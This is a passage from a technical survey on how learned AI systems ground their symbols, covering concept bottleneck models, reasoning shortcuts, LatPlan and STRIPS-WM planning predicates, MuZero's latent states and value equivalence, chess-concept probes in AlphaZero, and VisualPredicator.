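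If the named concepts are insufficient, an engineer can add a *side channel*, which passes extra information to the predictor openly. Havasi and colleagues use a few unlabelled yes-or-no concepts for this and measure how much the model needs them with a completeness score:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Completeness is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. In the task with three signs, two signs provide half a bit on average and the full input provides one bit, so completeness is 0.5. When people need an answer based on the named concepts alone, the system can average over the side channel's likely values.

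Researchers disagree about whether side channels make concepts harder to interpret and correct. Havasi and colleagues report higher accuracy with no harm to the concepts or to corrections. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* cites their work for the opposite view, that side channels sacrifice interpretability and the ability to correct concepts. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a side channel may carry information about a named concept, so correcting the concept leaves a second, uncorrected version in use. This risk is probably small when completeness is close to 1 and serious when it is low.

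A better set of concepts addresses the cause of leakage. With all three signs, a hard model could answer every case in the sign task correctly. But each new concept needs labels, and even a complete set does not remove leakage if the values stay graded. When Mahinpei and colleagues labelled all three signs and trained jointly, each output still contained information about the other two. They suggest comparing how well graded and hard concepts predict the label. If the graded concepts do much better, the concept set probably lacks something the task requires.

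### When the rules are learned too

If people label only the answers and the system also learns the rules, the wrong concepts and the wrong rules can cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. With β\* for the true rule and β for the learned one, a system fits the data whenever:

β(α(g)) = β\*(g)

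Some solutions differ from the true concepts and rule only in notation. The car might turn its "pedestrian" concept on when the road is clear and learn to stop when the concept is off. Bortolotti and colleagues accept a solution if each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from the order of the concepts and the labels of their values, and the learned rule undoes these changes. Any other solution that fits the training answers perfectly is a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

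The car with two concepts has 27 fitting remappings when its rule is fixed. Suppose a learned rule assigns "go" to m of the four concept vectors. The extractor can then map "neither" to any of these m vectors, and each of the three true "stop" vectors to any of the other 4 − m, which gives m × (4 − m)³ remappings. There are four such rules with m = 1, six with m = 2 and four with m = 3, so the total is 4 × 27 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 3 = 216. Eight of these differ from the truth only in notation, so learning the rule raises the number of shortcuts from 26 to 208. For a small version of the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

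Their identifiability theorem covers learned rules as well as fixed ones. If the same conditions hold, including extremality, and no joint shortcut has definite concept values and rules, then every system that fits the answers as well as possible has the right concepts and rules, apart from notation. Extremality holds for most of the bottleneck models they tested, though not for all bottleneck models.

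Their experiments fit the theory. The table gives F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels. Before scoring, the researchers matched its unnamed concepts to the true ones as well as they could. They scored the learned rule with the true concepts as input.

| Task | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 90 | 9 | 54 |
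| Classifying scenes of two to four objects | 99 | 19 | 1 |

The first task has no joint shortcuts, because the extractor reads each digit separately and the sums are informative enough. In the second task, the extractors tended to merge digits into a few groups, which makes sense because the answer depends only on whether each digit is odd.

A learned rule can also be wrong when the concepts are right. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the model to decide whether a sum is odd but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A shortcut that fits this data represents odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracts the second from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, which is correct, but the missing kind of pair gives −1. On the missing pairs, the model's F1 for answers was 1 out of 100 without extra supervision. It was still 1 when the rule also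 learned from true concepts paired with answers, and 40 with full concept labels alone. With both kinds of supervision it reached 97, but the learned rule still scored only 69 when it was given the true concepts.

On the odd-or-even task, entropy terms, reconstruction and contrastive learning did not improve the concepts or the rules, even when combined. Contrastive learning only stopped the extractor from merging different digits.

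## What do symbols mean when a system invents them for planning?

In the systems described so far, a person could have listed the right concepts in advance. Even the unnamed concepts in the last experiments had true values to compare them with. A robot that plans from camera images may have no such list, so its symbols have to come from the images and the effects of its actions. Without such a list, a symbol has no intended meaning to check it against, so it is less clear what would make it wrong.

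### Predicates and operators

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It describes each state by the predicates that are true in it, such as On(a, b), and each action by an *operator*. The operator's *preconditions* list what must be true or false before the action. Its *effects* list the predicates that the action makes true (add effects) and those it makes false (delete effects). If s is the set of true predicates, the action produces:

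new state = (s − delete effects) ∪ add effects

This notation, called STRIPS, dates from 1971. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) illustrates it with the eight-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. The operator for sliding a tile up requires that the tile is on a particular square and that the square above it is empty. Afterwards, the tile is on the upper square and the lower one is empty. A planner can solve the puzzle from a file of such operators without any other knowledge of tiles.

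A robot also needs a way to determine from its measurements whether a predicate is true. In *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, Li and Silver (2023) trained a neural network classifier for each predicate. Covers(block, target), for example, is true if the block completely covers the target. Their simulated robot started with one positive and one negative example per predicate, then asked an expert questions such as "Is On(block1, block2) true?". It asked when the classifiers' predictions were uncertain, and it moved blocks into ambiguous positions, such as half over a target, to ask about them.

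The robot learned its operators from recorded actions. It grouped recordings with the same kind of movement and the same effects. For each group, it took as preconditions whatever was true at the start of every recording. A person still chose the predicates, and the expert's answers determined their grounding, as in concept supervision.

### Symbols as sets of states

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argued in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018) that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs. In their account, a symbol is a test of whether a state belongs to a particular set, and the skills' preconditions and effects determine which sets matter.

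Suppose a robot can drive to a door and can open a door that is less than a metre away. The plan "drive, then open" is certain to work only if the robot can open the door from every state in which the drive can end. The plan is safe if the drive always ends between 0.5 and 0.8 metres from the door, but it may fail if the drive can end at 1.2 metres. To check this, the planner needs one symbol for the set of states in which the drive can end and another for the set of states from which opening works. It doesn't need a symbol for the door's colour, because colour affects neither skill.

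*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) builds on this idea. It treats two physical situations as the same abstract state if the same actions are possible in both, those actions have the same abstract outcomes, and both satisfy the same goals.

In the car example, people chose the names and the rule, and training then found a grounding. When a system invents symbols for planning, a symbol's role comes first and determines its grounding. By this standard, a car that can only stop or go needs just one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights. That symbol becomes inadequate only when the car has to treat the two differently, as an ambulance does.

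Whether a person can name such a set depends on the measurements that define it. Asai and Fukunaga note that in an earlier (2014) version of this work, the robot's inputs were already recognisable quantities, such as its distance from an object or the position of a switch, and people had named its skills. A set of pictures defined by thousands of pixel values may not be as easy to put into words as "less than a metre from the door".

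### LatPlan

Asai and Fukunaga's LatPlan system starts from pixels. One of its tasks is an eight-puzzle whose tiles show handwritten digits. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) developed the system further in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, a much longer paper with the same main title as the original.

The training data are pairs of pictures, one from before a move and one from after. Each picture is 42 by 42 pixels, and nothing in the data identifies the tiles or the move. The 2021 version used 5,000 pairs.

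LatPlan first trains an *autoencoder* to reconstruct pictures. Its encoder turns a picture into a list of zeros and ones, and its decoder redraws the picture from that list. The puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, so 19 bits are enough to tell them apart, but Asai and colleagues tried lists of 50, 100 and 300 bits.

The encoder cannot simply round its outputs during training, because rounding gives no useful gradient. Instead it computes a score l for each bit and outputs:

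z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(l + noise) / τ))

The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.5 during training. Without noise, a score of 2 gives an output of 0.60 at the start and 0.98 at the end, so the decoder gradually adapts to values near 0 and 1.

LatPlan next learns what the moves do to the bits. Its simplest version turns every observed pair into its own operator. If the bits change from 0011 to 0101, the preconditions are the four original values, and the effects are to turn the second bit on and the third bit off. This version cannot use a move that is missing from the data. A second version therefore uses another autoencoder to assign each change to one of 128 action labels, so it invents symbols for actions too. But its model of the actions stays inside the network, where an ordinary planner cannot use it.

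The 2021 version restricts the network so that its actions translate into operators. For each action and bit, it learns a number e and computes:

new bit = 1 if m(old bit) + e > 0, and 0 otherwise

The function m is increasing. Suppose m(0) = −1 and m(1) = 1. Then the new bit is always 1 when e = 3, always 0 when e = −3, and the same as the old bit when e = 0. Because m is increasing, no value of e can turn 0 into 1 and also 1 into 0, so each action adds a bit, deletes it or leaves it alone, as STRIPS requires. Training occasionally makes m decreasing for some bit, and the program then splits the action into two. The most advanced version learns preconditions in the same way, by predicting the earlier state from the later one.

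LatPlan can now write a planning file. The file for a 15-puzzle made from a photograph lists 200 predicates, z0 to z199, and fewer than 400 actions. Action a1, for example, requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, and makes z60 true and z87 false. The encoder converts pictures of the start and goal into bits, and an ordinary planner finds a sequence of actions between them. A simulator computes the bits after each action, and the decoder draws them as pictures.

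The simplest version, which was given every possible move in advance, solved an eight-puzzle that needs 31 moves, the most any eight-puzzle needs, and a four-disk Towers of Hanoi in 15. The harder test used the version that learned actions from a sample of moves. Asai and Fukunaga made 100 problems of each kind by making random moves from the goal, and gave the system three minutes for each problem. In LightsOut, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, and the aim is to turn all the lights off. The table shows how many problems the system solved.

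| Puzzle | 7 random moves | 14 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle with handwritten digits | 72 | 6 |
| Eight-puzzle from a photograph of a mandrill | 100 | 9 |
| Eight-puzzle from a photograph of a spider | 94 | 29 |
| LightsOut | 100 | 59 |
| LightsOut with a distorted picture | 96 | 75 |

Most failures were timeouts, because each search step ran several networks many times. That was one reason for producing a planning file, which lets a standard planner search without calling the networks.

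### Why a bit has no fixed meaning

Suppose the pictures show two lights, each on or off, and the encoder has two bits. There are 24 ways to assign the four codes to the four pictures. In eight of them, each bit stands for one light. In the other 16, one bit stands for whether the lights differ. All 24 satisfy the reconstruction objective, as the renamed digits did, so retraining from a different random start may produce a different assignment.

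The action model narrows the choice of encoding. Take the action "turn on the right light". If the two bits stand for "left is on" and "right is on", its operator has one effect, which is to turn on the second bit. If they stand for "left is on" and "the lights differ", the action must turn the second bit off when the left light is on and turn it on otherwise, and no single operator can do both. Later versions of LatPlan train the encoder and the operators together, so that the encoder learns bits whose changes the operators can express.

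Asai and colleagues illustrate this with eight states arranged like the corners of a cube, with moves along the edges. A well-chosen three-bit code describes all the moves with only six patterns of bit changes, whereas a shuffled code in their example needs 18. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the codes to the corners, exactly 48 need only six patterns, and these differ only in the order of the bits and in which value counts as "true". In this small example, requiring the simplest operators therefore determines the bits up to notation, which is the same standard that Bortolotti and colleagues apply to learned concepts and rules.

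Real tasks are less regular, and Asai and colleagues allowed up to 6,000 action labels, so the codes can be much less orderly. The numbering is also arbitrary, so z36 in one trained network is unrelated to z36 in another.

Even within one trained network, a bit can change its value for the same picture, which Asai and colleagues call the *symbol stability problem*. If the encoder gives a bit a probability near 0.5, random sampling inside the network or a little noise in the pixels may flip it. The redrawn picture can still be perfect, because the decoder learns to ignore bits that vary at random.

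The planner treats every distinct list of bits as a distinct state, even if the lists differ only in bits that vary at random. If ten bits vary at random, a single arrangement of tiles has 1,024 codes. The planner may then explore the same arrangement many times. It may also find no plan, because the known moves lead to one code for an arrangement and the next moves start from a different code for it.

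The usual training objective encourages such bits, because it includes a penalty that pulls each bit towards a probability of 0.5 unless the picture requires otherwise. Asai and colleagues replace 0.5 with a small value such as 0.1. The penalty for a bit with probability q is then:

q log(q / 0.1) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.9)

The penalty is 0 at q = 0.1, 0.51 at q = 0.5 and 2.30 at q = 1. A bit that doesn't improve the picture therefore settles near 0.1, and a bit becomes true only if this improves the picture enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the random sampling, so a bit at 0.1 always comes out as 0.

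Both remedies help a trained network give the same scene the same bits. A bit needs this consistency to be grounded, but even a perfectly stable bit may be hard to interpret, because it may stand for "the lights differ" or for something that has no name.

### Predicates that make planning fast

LatPlan's bits have to preserve whatever the decoder needs to redraw the picture, including details that don't affect any action. One can instead judge predicates by how much they help the planner.

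Li and Silver's robot plans at two levels. It first finds an abstract plan, such as "pick up the block, then place it on the target", using only predicates and operators. It then tries exact grasps and positions for each step. If it finds none that work, it tries another abstract plan.

Suppose that each failed attempt takes two seconds and that the robot has no predicate for whether a target is free. It may try nine plans that place a block on an occupied target before it finds one that works, which takes about 20 seconds. With the predicate, the planner excludes those nine plans, and the whole search might take three seconds. Fifty more predicates that exclude no bad plans would only slow the abstract search.

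*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) selects predicates by how much planning time they save, so the predicates a system keeps depend on the tasks it learned from. If nothing blocked a target in those tasks, a predicate for unblocked targets would save no time, and there would be no reason to keep it, however basic it seems to a person. The system might keep a combination of conditions that has no everyday name because it rules out many bad plans. Understanding such a predicate requires looking at the plans it rules out as well as the states in which it is true.

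### Predicates from a graph of transitions

STRIPS-WM derives its predicates from the actions, without reconstructing any pictures. Other systems use names from a language model or search over continuous states, but STRIPS-WM does neither. Each training example is a picture, the number of an action and the picture after the action. Action 12 might be "pick up the banana from slot 3", but the system receives only the number, not the description.

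An encoder gives each picture a discrete code. It is trained together with two networks. One predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and the other predicts the action from the codes before and after it. Predicting the action discourages the encoder from discarding what actions change. All pictures with the same code become one node of a graph, and every recorded action becomes an arrow from one node to another.

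A constraint solver then assigns a list of bits to each node and an operator to each action. An action's preconditions must hold wherever the action appears in the data, and its effects should produce the bits of the next node. These requirements are too weak, because an operator without preconditions is compatible with every recorded success. The solver therefore treats an action as impossible at a node where the data contain other actions but not that one. It can make exceptions, since the robot may never have tried the action there. It selects the solution with the fewest unexplained transitions, exceptions, effects and preconditions, in that order of priority.

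Without the assumption about missing actions, the symbols became useless for planning. In both table-setting tasks that Ajith and Chamzas tested, the solver assigned only two different lists of bits to all the scenes. These were enough to explain every recorded transition, but no plan succeeded, which is the planning counterpart of a reasoning shortcut. Requiring the solver to use at least the true number of states did not fix this, because the operators still allowed thousands of actions that never appeared in the data.

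Finally, another network learns to predict the bits directly from pictures, and a simple search finds the shortest plan. The table shows results for stacking three identical blocks and arranging five objects in seven slots on a tabletop. "True states" counts only the situations that the data cover.

| Task | Actions | True states | States found | Predicates | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
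| Blocks | 18 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 100% |
| Table, simulated | 70 | 101 | 101 | 35 | Lower for long plans |
| Table, real photographs | 64 | 71 | 71 | 35 | 100% |

With the real photographs, the encoder split the 71 states into 111 nodes. The solver gave some of these nodes the same bits, which left 71 different lists of bits. A search that followed only the recorded arrows between nodes succeeded in 93.5% of cases, so the operators added something that the graph alone lacked.

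Ajith and Chamzas also tested an adapted version of LatPlan on the blocks. It distinguished 13 of the 16 states and solved 67 of 600 problems. When they gave the same 13-state graph to their own solver, it solved 113. LatPlan's original form, which invents its own actions, found only two to four states. Ajith and Chamzas developed a competing system and chose the task, so the low scores are weak evidence about LatPlan in general. The rise from 67 to 113 is more informative because the graph was the same.

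### What a person can read

LatPlan's pictures let a person follow a plan without knowing what any of the bits mean. But the decoder can draw clear pictures of impossible states. When Asai and Fukunaga decoded random bits and passed the result through the autoencoder several times, the blurry image became a sharp picture of an eight-puzzle with two tiles numbered 1. They therefore used separate programs to check the finished plans against each puzzle's rules.

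Pictures also don't show why the planner chose one plan over another. In one of the table-setting problems, the robot holds a peach and has to put it in slot 4, move a soup can to slot 2 and pick up a mug. Four actions would be enough, but the shortest route through the recorded transitions takes 20 and moves the mug and a banana out of the way and back again. The direct route was missing from the graph because the training data had no example of the peach in slot 4 with the can in the robot's hand and the mug still in its place. Someone who watched the plan might instead look for an obstacle on the table.

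LatPlan's operators don't explain what its symbols mean, because both the actions and the predicates are just numbered. An operator may show that action a1 changes bit z60, but that doesn't help a reader who knows neither what a1 does nor what z60 represents. This resembles Harnad's example of learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition uses more unfamiliar words. Only the encoder and decoder link LatPlan's symbols to the world. STRIPS-WM is easier to read because its actions are skills the robot already had, so people can restore the skills' names after training.

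For the blocks, these names are enough to work out all nine predicates. The published operators fit a layout in which positions 1, 2 and 3 are the bottoms of three stacks, 4, 5 and 6 are the middles, and 7, 8 and 9 are the tops. Only picking from and placing at position 4 change b4, for example, and placing a block at position 7 requires b4. So b4 must mean that the first stack has at least two blocks. The same reasoning gives a reading that agrees with every operator in all 16 states:

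| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| b4, b3, b5 | Stack 1, 2 or 3, respectively, has at least two blocks |
| b8, b7, b6 | Stack 1, 2 or 3, respectively, has three blocks |
| b0 | Only one of these holds: stack 1 has a block, stack 2 has a block, stack 3 has at least two |
| b1 | Only one of these holds: stack 1 has a block, stack 3 has a block, stack 2 has at least two |
| b2 | Two of these hold: stack 2 has a block, stack 3 has a block, stack 1 has at least two |

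Six of the predicates are easy to name, but the other three are bookkeeping devices that nobody would write by hand. No predicate represents whether the robot's hand is empty, although every action depends on it, so the planner can only infer this from combinations of predicates. For example, the robot can pick up the middle block of the first stack if b2 and b4 are both true, which in this task never happens while it is holding a block.

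A person would probably use ten predicates, nine for the positions and one for the hand. Each of the 18 actions would then have two effects, 36 in total. The learned version has nine predicates and 30 effects, so it is better by the solver's criteria, which do not include readability.

This kind of decoding is much harder in the simulated table task, which has 35 predicates and 70 actions. Picking up the banana from slot 1 sets the values of five bits, and picking it up from slot 4 sets the values of five others. In a hand-written version, both actions would make "holding the banana" true. The small amount of data may be part of the reason for the difference. The system learned from 101 of the 6,720 possible arrangements of the five objects, assuming each slot has room for one object and the robot holds at most one. Its predicates only have to distinguish those 101, so they can rely on coincidences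 that would disappear with more data.

The groundings are also reliable only for arrangements of this kind. When Ajith and Chamzas ran the plans on a simulated robot arm, the network output the correct predicate values for at least 99.7% of pictures that showed one of the 101 states. But the robot sometimes left an object between two slots. The network then still output a value for each of the 35 predicates, but these values were unreliable, and the robot could not recover.

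## What does a learned state mean when a search plans over it?

LatPlan and STRIPS-WM turn pictures into true-or-false predicates before a planner begins its search. A search can also run on states that are just lists of real numbers. The best-known example is MuZero, a game-playing program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

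MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, also combined a neural network with a search, but it used a game engine that contained the rules to compute each new position. When AlphaZero plays chess, every state in its search is therefore a legal position, at any depth. In MuZero, a neural network computes the states, and they may not correspond to any position. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes searching true game states from searching learned hidden states.

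### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The *representation* function h turns the observations so far, such as a Go board or a game screen, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(observations).
- The *dynamics* function g takes a state and a possible action and computes a reward and the next state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction* function f computes a policy and a value from a state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The policy gives each action a probability, and the value estimates the total future reward. In a board game this is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

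MuZero selects moves using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It encodes the current position with h and builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches one that the search has not tried. Then g computes the state after that move, and f estimates that state's value. The search includes this estimate in the running average for every move along the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero favours the move that the simulations visited most often.

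Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position and applies g five times, using the actions from the recording. At each step it compares the predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over the steps

The target for the reward is the recorded reward. The target for the value is the final result in board games, while in Atari it is the rewards of the next few steps plus an estimate of the rest. The target for the policy is the share of search visits each move received. The full loss also penalizes large weights.

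This loss never compares a hidden state with a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Unlike LatPlan's bits, it doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the position. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules in its search, and it set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

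### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* why such a model can be good enough. A planner typically improves its value estimates with the *Bellman update*, which replaces the value of a state with the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

new value of s = average of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

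The average is over the policy's actions and their possible results, and the discount γ is a number below 1. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and value function in the set.

Suppose moving north leads to a square with a value of 0.6, the move has no reward, and γ is 0.9. The update is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A false model in which the move leads to a square worth 0.4 or one worth 0.8, with equal probability, also gives 0.54. If we add a second value function that assigns these three squares 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, the true model gives 0.18 and the false one still gives 0.54, so the models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model is left. With 100 states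 and four actions, four suitable policies and 100 independent functions are enough to determine every transition.

A value-equivalent model may also merge different situations. Imagine a simulated car that can wait or drive. At a red light or a pedestrian, driving on has a reward of −10 and ends the episode. Waiting has no reward and leads to a clear road, where driving earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 in both situations. The rewards, the values and the best action are all the same, so MuZero could use one state for both without any loss. If someone trained a decoder to draw that state, the best it could do would be a blur of a traffic light and a person. The two situations need separate states only if the rewards differ, as they would for an ambulance that may pass a red light. (MuZero may keep them apart anyway, because its loss doesn't penalise extra information.)

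*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) only requires a model to give each policy the right long-run value. Many different models meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and a planner that uses any of them still finds the best policy. One such model of a small maze included diagonal moves that the real maze does not allow.

This guarantee requires correct values for all deterministic policies, which always select the same action in the same state. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero's loss limits the error only for the policy MuZero currently follows. A search is useful because it considers other courses of action, but the theory gives no guarantee for those. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) add in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses in this family, as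 normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function.

### Do predicted states match real ones?

MuZero can get a state for a later situation by encoding the situation with h once it occurs, or by predicting the state with g from an earlier one. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) compared the two on a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true situation consists of the car's position and velocity. The researchers projected MuZero's four-number states into three dimensions to plot them.

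The encoded states largely preserved the layout of positions and velocities, although MuZero had learned only from rewards. But the layout was warped to put states of similar value close together. Two situations with nearly the same position and velocity could be encoded far apart if the car needed a long detour to get from one to the other. The predicted states followed a different path from the encoded ones and seemed to occupy another region. So even if we know what an encoded state stands for, we can't assume that the same numbers mean the same thing when g produces them.

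In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder along with MuZero on five games to make the states visible. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate after a few predicted moves and blurry after 20. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for about five steps, the number used in training, and then became much worse, especially for small moving objects. The table shows what the decoder could draw from encoded states, before any prediction, and how very large searches affected play.

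| Game | Picture decoded from encoded states | Effect of very large searches |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones correct | Better play |
| Gomoku | Some blurry, wrong stones | Better play |
| Pong | Ball blurry | No change |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Worse play |
| Ms. Pacman | No moving object clear | Worse play |

MuZero scored about 359 points per game in Breakout, which would be hard without any information about the ball. The ball covers very few pixels, so the state may have contained information about it that the decoder failed to draw.

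Training the decoder also changes the states it is meant to reveal, because it pushes them to describe the screen. It had no consistent effect on playing strength. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise found that a reconstruction loss hardly changed MuZero's performance but made its model more faithful. An ordinary MuZero's states are therefore probably less faithful than these pictures suggest.

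More recent work tests other systems in the same way. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different situations must have different states, and for every situation s and action a:

predict(encode(s), a) = encode(the situation after a)

The merged state for red lights and pedestrians satisfies the equation but breaks the other condition. To test the equation, the researchers measured the percentage of the variation in the encoded states that the predicted states explained. They studied DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, none of which uses a tree search.

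In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright. TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865 when given a single camera frame and the true velocities, almost as much as the 878 it earned with the full physical state. But its predicted states scored only 5% after 30 steps. LeWM earned only 195, although its predicted states scored 94%. TD-MPC2 also has a learned policy, which may compensate for a poor model. LeWM depends on planning with its model, and the swing takes longer than 30 steps. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a system's states track the world, at least in simple tasks like this.

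### Why the search still works

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model can evaluate actions that MuZero would not take. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the true rewards. When the actions were ones MuZero would choose, the predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences and got worse over longer ones. The errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose.

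The search avoids many of these errors because of how it selects moves. At each state in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, n is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that state. The factor c is about 1.25 in small searches. The table gives an invented example with 16 visits. Its last column shows the scores if equal probabilities of one third replace the policy.

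| Move | Q | n | P | Score | Score with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 11 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.55 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.13 |

The search tries B next if it uses the policy, and C if it doesn't. MuZero rarely makes move C, and its model probably predicts the consequences badly. When He and colleagues gave all moves equal probabilities, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. The same search did far better when it used the true model instead of the learned one. They conclude that the policy keeps the search where the model is accurate, and that this also limits how much planning can improve on the policy.

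The test was harder than normal play because it replaced MuZero's value estimates with random continuations inside the model. The result may not carry over to Go either. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it still matched a search that used the real rules.

Averaging also helps. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, the average of several predicted values along a line of play was much more accurate than a single value, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. If three estimates are wrong by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, their average is right. Averaging doesn't make the states themselves more accurate, and it can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the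 search ran to thousands of simulations, possibly because the accumulated errors became too large.

Some states in the search tree could not match any possible position. In Gomoku, the search placed stones on occupied points and continued after one side had won. In one line of play, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so. The decoded boards were blurry, but the value still correctly favoured Black. In general, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of the game. Such states are useful to the search even though they are not grounded in any possible board.

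### Hidden states and planning symbols

The numbers in MuZero's states come in an arbitrary order, like the predicates that LatPlan and STRIPS-WM invent. As with STRIPS-WM, people know what the actions are, so they can read a planned sequence of moves without understanding the states in between.

But a person can work out what some of STRIPS-WM's predicates mean from its operators. MuZero has only the weights of its dynamics function, and a single action may change every number in the state slightly, so a person can interpret little of the state without a decoder or a similar tool.

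The two kinds of state also fail differently. A single unstable bit can keep LatPlan from finding a plan, because its search has to check whether two states are the same. MuZero's search never makes this check and needs only roughly correct values, so a small error in a state may do no harm. This makes MuZero more robust, but a successful plan is also weaker evidence that its states are right.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

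In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine which position each state in the search represents, but it remains unclear what the network recognises in that position when it estimates the value and suggests moves. Researchers have studied this with *probes*, small models trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activity.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the probes found one of these concepts, the "bishop pair" (the advantage of still having both bishops), most clearly late in training and in the network's middle to late layers. Many concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. These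 results show that the network contains information about the concepts, but not that it uses that information to select moves.

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that a person has already thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for new ones in AlphaZero. The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that involves only a few values. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that appeared new when they compared AlphaZero's games with human games. Then they made chess puzzles for each concept and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters, with parts of AlphaZero's search tree as an explanation.

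The grandmasters got better at solving the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because people could apply what the researchers extracted. But the improvement doesn't prove the grandmasters learned the same concept as the network, since a different idea may lead to the same moves. The researchers also looked for a single concept behind each plan, and a plan may depend on several.

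The network also does some of the planning itself, outside the search tree. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In some positions, the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play before any search began. The network may therefore assign a move a high initial probability because of a continuation that never appears in the tree.

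## Do names from language models settle what a predicate means?

LatPlan and STRIPS-WM number their predicates, so people have to work out the meanings from pictures and operators. Some newer systems instead get their predicates from a language model, with names such as IsEraser or JugInMachine that a person can read immediately.

In some of these systems the name also affects the computation. Renaming the car's concepts G1, G2 and G3 changed nothing, because its network never received the names. The newer systems often test a predicate by sending a camera picture and the predicate's name, or a sentence based on the name, to a *vision-language model* (a language model that also accepts images). If someone renamed IsEraser to G1, the query would no longer indicate what to look for. The name therefore helps determine the grounding, but the grounding also depends on how accurately the model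 answers. The predicate's role depends on operators the system learns from a small amount of data.

### Learning from failed plans

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave a simulated robot ready-made skills, such as Pick and Place, and the predicates that describe its goals. At first its operators had almost no preconditions, so many of its plans failed. The robot learned from both its failures and its successes.

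Each new predicate is a short Python function. Holding(block), for example, checks the gripper's sensor and returns "false" if the fingers are open. Otherwise it crops the picture to the robot and the block and queries the vision-language model about whether the robot is holding that block. Other functions use only existing predicates, such as one that checks whether a balance has the same number of blocks on each side.

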